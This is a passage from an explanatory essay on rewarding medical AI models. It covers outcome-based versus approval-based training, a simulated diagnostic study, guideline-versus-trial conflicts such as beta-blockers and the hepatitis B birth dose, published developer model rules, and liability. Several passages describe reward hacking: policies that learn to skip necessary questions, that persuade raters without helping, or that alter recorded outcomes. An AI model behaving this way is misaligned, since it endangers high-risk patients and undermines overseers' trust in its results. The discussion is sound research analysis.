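They measured uncertainty as entropy, and λ here sets the weight of the extra credit. If an answer changes the odds between two conditions from 50:50 to 90:10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With a λ of 0.2, the question earns about 0.07, which more than covers its cost. Murphy and Saenz used the extra credit only in training and evaluated every model on the outcome reward:

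| Diagnostic task | Untrained | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value, all patients | 0.251 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Average value, high-risk patients | 0.160 | 0.098 | 0.157 |
| Moderate-risk patients with at least one near-optimal attempt in 12 | 26% | 38% | 67% |
| Questions per patient | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Training on outcomes raised the average score partly by making the policy ask fewer questions, and high-risk patients did worse. The best possible policy asks about 3.9 questions per patient. For one high-risk patient who needed emergency treatment, it chose that treatment after four questions. The policy trained on outcomes most often asked that patient one question and then admitted them to the hospital.

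Rare emergencies have little influence on an average reward. Suppose asking one fewer question raises the reward by 0.03 for each of 58 ordinary patients without changing their treatment, but lowers it by 0.66 for each of two emergency patients. The gains total 1.74 and the losses 1.32, so training favors dropping the question.

The figures for high-risk patients are only suggestive, because the test included just two of them among its 60 patients. The improvement for the 35 moderate-risk patients is better evidence, and it held on average over three training runs. In a task on dosing blood thinners, however, the dense reward with a λ of 0.2 led the model to ask 4.1 questions when about three were optimal, and its average value fell. In a task on refilling prescriptions, after the model had learned from good examples, both rewards raised its overall average value but lowered its value for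 high-risk patients from 0.195 to less than 0.05.

Murphy and Saenz calculated the extra credit in this study from the simulator's known probabilities, not from expert judgment. A real clinic doesn't have those probabilities, so a developer would have to estimate how informative each question is from records or ask physicians, and either source would add errors to the reward. The study is good evidence that rewarding only results can teach a model to skip necessary steps, but weaker evidence that expert approval of those steps would work as well as the calculated credit did.

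### When each risk is greater

For a single piece of advice, approval is usually riskier to train hard against than outcomes are. The policy controls every word the rater reads, and it can become more persuasive without becoming more helpful. An outcome from a randomized comparison is harder to exploit, provided the policy can't alter the record. The main worry is then too little data, because the harder the policy is trained, the more it fits the noise.

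Outcomes are riskier to train on when the policy acts over many steps and can affect what is later recorded, for example by writing the notes or choosing which tests to order. They are also riskier when serious harm is rare, because a small gain on every ordinary patient can outweigh it. In these cases, a developer should limit the policy to steps that overseers can assess and measure results for high-risk patients separately.

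Mistakes that experts share do damage even when a model isn't trained hard, and better graders, stable criteria and approval of each step don't correct them. The case for training on outcomes is therefore strongest where experts agree and good trials or randomized follow-up are available to check their judgments.

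## What should a model say when the guideline and the trials disagree?

Guideline panels can take years to respond to a trial that contradicts their recommendations, and patients keep asking questions in the meantime. A medical answer can make claims about what experts recommend, what the evidence shows, and what the person asking should do. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong, so a developer who gives the whole answer one score can't tell from that score which claims were right.

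### One answer in three parts

A 62-year-old man had a heart attack last week, and his ejection fraction is 60%, which is normal. His doctor wants him to start a beta-blocker. He has read that these drugs can make people tired, and he asks a chatbot whether he needs one. Guidelines and recent trials point in different directions for people like him. A hypothetical answer could report both and add some advice:

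| Claim | What the chatbot tells him | What a developer would check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Guidelines have recommended a beta-blocker for most people after a heart attack. | The text of a named guideline, with its date, or a survey of cardiologists |
| Evidence | In recent trials, people with a normal ejection fraction did about as well without one over three to four years. | A graded review of the trials |
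| Advice | If avoiding tiredness matters a lot to you, ask your doctor about going without. Check first whether you have another reason to take it, such as an irregular heartbeat. | His values and medical history, together with the evidence |

The consensus claim is the easiest to score, because a grader can look up the guideline. The claim earns full marks if it describes the recommendation correctly, even if the recommendation is wrong. If the policy estimates what cardiologists do, the developer needs a survey to score the estimate. If the policy estimates that 80% would prescribe the drug and the survey finds 60%, the squared error is 0.04.

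A grader can score the evidence claim for direction, size and certainty, much as Gumus does with Cochrane reviews. An answer that called the drug useless would lose points, because the trials can't rule out a small benefit. The grader also needs a review that people have already graded, because models can misjudge evidence even when they have the studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and Sun, 2025), 24 models had access to the same studies as the reviewers, but they were overconfident and, unlike the human experts, showed no skepticism toward low-quality findings. Tayebi Arasteh could recover the strength of the evidence from models' internal representations, but not from the grades they stated. Training on a separate score for the evidence claim might teach a model to state the strength it already represents.

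Suppose the drug prevents one serious event in every 200 people, which is small enough for the trials to have missed, and leaves 10 in 200 persistently tired. Taking it makes sense for someone who considers a serious event more than ten times as bad as persistent tiredness. A man who considers it 20 times as bad should probably take the drug, while one who considers it only 5 times as bad probably shouldn't. A developer could give the policy both men's questions and reward it only if its advice changes to match their priorities.

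Suppose the policy writes two flawed answers to the original question. Answer A describes the guideline correctly but adds that trials have proved the drug will extend this man's life. Answer B describes the trials correctly but tells him that guidelines no longer recommend the drug. Both give the same sensible advice, so each gets two claims out of three right and scores 0.67. GRPO compares each answer with the group average, which is also 0.67, so the policy learns nothing from either mistake.

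With separate scores, A is 0.5 above average on consensus and 0.5 below on evidence, and B is the reverse. If the developer applies each score only to the sentences that make the claim it grades, the update favors A's sentence about the guideline and B's sentence about the trials. This requires a grader that can identify which claim each sentence makes, and some sentences will make both.

An answer can also get all three claims right and still mislead, for example by mentioning the trials only in its last line. A developer could check for this by asking people who have read the answer what the guideline recommends and what the trials found.

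### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models, and some bear on conflicts between experts and evidence. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to disagree with experts when there is good reason to. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. These rules mostly concern the evidence claim.

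In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it isn't vouching for tarot. By the same reasoning, a model could report what a guideline recommends without endorsing it. But a patient who asks about a heart drug will probably take such a report as advice, and Anthropic asks for more care where an answer could cause harm, as with alternative medicine.

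OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. The two could conflict over the beta-blocker, since the professional norm may be to prescribe it. An answer can avoid much of this conflict by reporting the norm and then separately explaining the doubt about it.

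An example in an earlier version of the Spec treats consensus as evidence. When a user asks for a paragraph against conversion therapy, the sample answer in OpenAI (2025) begins with what "major medical bodies" have found. Citing them is reasonable when they agree with the research. But a policy trained on many such examples could learn to cite an official position whenever a user asks about evidence.

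The rule on human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec mainly applies to the advice a model gives. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should raise consequences a user may have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Training examples about guidelines would have the same problem if the guideline and the trials always agreed.

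Models don't always follow written rules. In tests described on OpenAI's alignment blog, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match its constitution.

### Models that give outdated medical answers

A model can't report that trials contradict a guideline if it has learned only the older view. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked for this problem using questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. They found 1,535, and the conclusion had changed in 512 of them. They then asked eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, to answer from memory whether research supported each claim, refuted it or hadn't settled it.

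The models gave the outdated conclusion 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give it 33% of the time, so some of these rates, but not all, are clearly above chance. Two models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the newest conclusions better than the old ones. In 237 of the 512 questions, the old conclusion was that there wasn't enough evidence, so many of the newer conclusions settled an open question rather than reversing an earlier answer.

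There is better evidence for why old conclusions might persist. OLMo's training text is public, and Vladika and colleagues found that the titles of older reviews appear in it more often than those of recent ones. An older finding has had more time to spread to news stories, websites and other papers, so a model may see the outdated conclusion many times for each time it sees the correction. Adding one search result to the prompt improved the answers.

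But giving a model the new guideline doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), 14 models received old recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines, in a test covering 1,709 revisions. Of the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best, 98.0% reflected the change and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included every clinically relevant part of the revision.

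A small model, Qwen3-4B, did much worse when one recommendation had replaced another. It recognized 94.5% of these replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Omissions were more common than outdated advice, which remained in 5.9% of its answers to all kinds of revision. Instructing it to prioritize the new evidence lowered that figure to 4.3% without clearly improving the share of complete answers. In a sample that two clinicians checked, 61 of the 144 incomplete answers were clinically incorrect.

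Zeng and colleagues treat the revised guideline as the correct answer, so their test mostly measures whether a model gets the consensus right. A model could get a perfect score and still recommend a beta-blocker to the man with the normal ejection fraction, as long as the guideline recommended one.

### Which consensus? US vaccine advice in 2025 and 2026

The consensus claim is harder to score when official bodies contradict each other. For years, American parents could largely rely on one set of vaccine recommendations, which the expert Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices worked on with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how organizations of pediatricians, family physicians and nurses helped the committee evaluate each vaccine. The committee's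 decisions also affected who could get a vaccine and whether insurance would pay for it.

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all the committee's 17 members and appointed new ones. That December, the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, the parents would decide with their doctor. The CDC adopted the change the same month, but the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) kept recommending the birth dose for all newborns. The AAP approves its own childhood schedule, which it explains to parents in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026).

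Suppose a developer had been training a model that month on questions about the birth dose. The reward would have depended on where it got its idea of consensus:

| Source of the reward | Effect of the CDC's change |
|---|---|
| Rubric linked to the CDC's schedule | stops rewarding a birth dose for every baby |
| Rubric linked to the AAP's schedule | keeps rewarding it |
| Pediatricians' ratings | depends on which body the raters follow |
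| Graded evidence | changes only if the evidence has changed |

No new trial had overturned the birth dose, so a reward linked to the CDC would have changed because a different committee had judged the question. Anthropic's clause about government bodies matters in cases like this. But always preferring the professional society would be no safer, since such societies have also supported practices that trials later overturned.

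For the consensus claim, the answer should name both bodies and give each one's recommendation and its date. The developer doesn't have to choose between the two. An answer that says only that "experts disagree" should get partial credit at most, because a parent could take it to mean that pediatricians are evenly split.

The answer then needs a claim about the evidence, or two official positions will look equally well supported whether or not they are. It should explain that most babies infected at birth develop a lifelong infection, and that a negative test in the mother makes infection at birth very unlikely, although tests can miss cases and a baby can catch the virus from someone else later. To decide, the parents may also need to know whether their insurance covers the dose, which can depend on the official recommendation.

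### The case for deferring to standard practice

A cautious developer might prefer a model that recommends whatever most doctors would do, partly because of liability. In a malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. Lawyers often use guidelines as evidence of this standard. A doctor who withheld a beta-blocker because of a chatbot's interpretation of the trials could be harder to defend than one who followed the guideline.

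The patient's doctor may also have information that the model lacks. The man with the normal ejection fraction might have an irregular heartbeat that he forgot to mention, and the doctor might be prescribing the beta-blocker for that. If he refuses it because of the model's answer, he loses a treatment that the trials didn't test for his situation.

Then there is the number of people who use these models. Suppose that departing from a guideline helps 1 patient in 1,000 when the model is right and harms 3 in 1,000 when it is wrong. If a million patients follow such advice and the model is right for 70% of them, it helps 700 and harms 900. In general, departing does more good than harm only if the chance of being right is above

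harm / (harm + benefit)

which is 3/4 here. The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula, so having millions of users doesn't by itself raise the standard of proof. It does make mistakes less independent. A thousand doctors will make different mistakes, whereas one model may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. But a model that defers to an outdated guideline repeats that mistake to everyone too.

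### Why deference can make things worse

Experiments with mock juries suggest another problem with deference. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases published in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain that an AI system had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In another, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and jurors sided with the patient 78.7% of the time. Both rates were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

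Suppose juries treat advice about drugs the same way. A doctor who knows the recent trials might want to leave out the beta-blocker, but the hospital's AI system recommends it because the guideline does. If the doctor leaves it out and the patient has another heart attack, the doctor has gone against both the guideline and the AI. A model that always defers to the guideline would add to the legal pressure to follow it, even though the model's recommendation contains no independent evidence. Doctors could respond by practicing more defensive medicine, which Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, already fears will happen with scans.

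This is an extrapolation, because the mock cases involved missed findings on scans rather than disputes over treatment. The AI was also right in both scenarios, which made the radiologist look worse. Bettelheim reports that experts see few legal precedents for how AI will affect malpractice cases. The rules may also change, since the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that would protect clinicians when AI products harm patients.

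Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI system's error rate. That is a good reason for a model to state its uncertainty in a form that doctors can keep in the record. If the model notes that guidelines recommend a beta-blocker but recent trials found no clear benefit at the patient's ejection fraction, a doctor can point to the note when explaining either choice.

The arguments for deference mostly concern the advice. They are good reasons for a model to tell patients to talk to their doctor before stopping or refusing a prescribed drug, but much weaker reasons for it to overstate the evidence. If the model leaves out the trials, the patient can't ask the doctor about them, and the doctor doesn't get a chance to explain why this case is different.

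### Disagreements that outcome data can't settle

Two people can accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do. One question in *Facts Fade Fast* is whether long-term antibiotics help children who keep getting urinary infections. In 2011 Cochrane's reviewers wanted larger trials. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may prevent some infections, but the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against greater bacterial resistance.

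Larger trials could measure the benefit and the resistance more precisely, but they couldn't determine how many resistant infections in future patients are worth risking to spare one child an infection now. Two pediatricians could agree on every number and still give different advice, because one gives more weight to the child being treated and the other to future patients.

A developer can check whether two experts disagree about facts or values by giving both the same figures and asking again. If they now agree, the dispute was about facts, and a trial or a better review could have settled it. If they still disagree, they probably differ in values. Many disputes involve both. The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must state outright that it is an AI may have had different expectations about how users would react, and may also have differed on whether users are owed that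 statement even if it changes nothing. A study could test only their expectations about users' reactions.

The hepatitis B dispute is also about both facts and values. How often a baby becomes infected despite the mother's negative test is a question of fact. Whether to vaccinate every baby by default or leave the choice to parents depends partly on how one weighs parental choice against protecting the few babies who would otherwise be infected.

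Training on outcomes still requires someone to decide which outcomes count. If the reward counts only deaths and heart attacks, it gives no weight to tiredness from a beta-blocker, and the policy will recommend the drug for even a tiny benefit. Adding a quality-of-life score gives tiredness some weight, but the developer chooses that weight for every patient.

When the consequences fall mainly on the person asking, the model can weigh them by how much each one matters to that person. It can ask how much the tiredness would bother him or, if he doesn't want to say, give advice that covers both possibilities. When the consequences also fall on other people, as with antibiotic resistance, his preferences can't be the only ones that count. The developer then needs a rule for weighing other people's interests, and should publish it so that patients and doctors can object.
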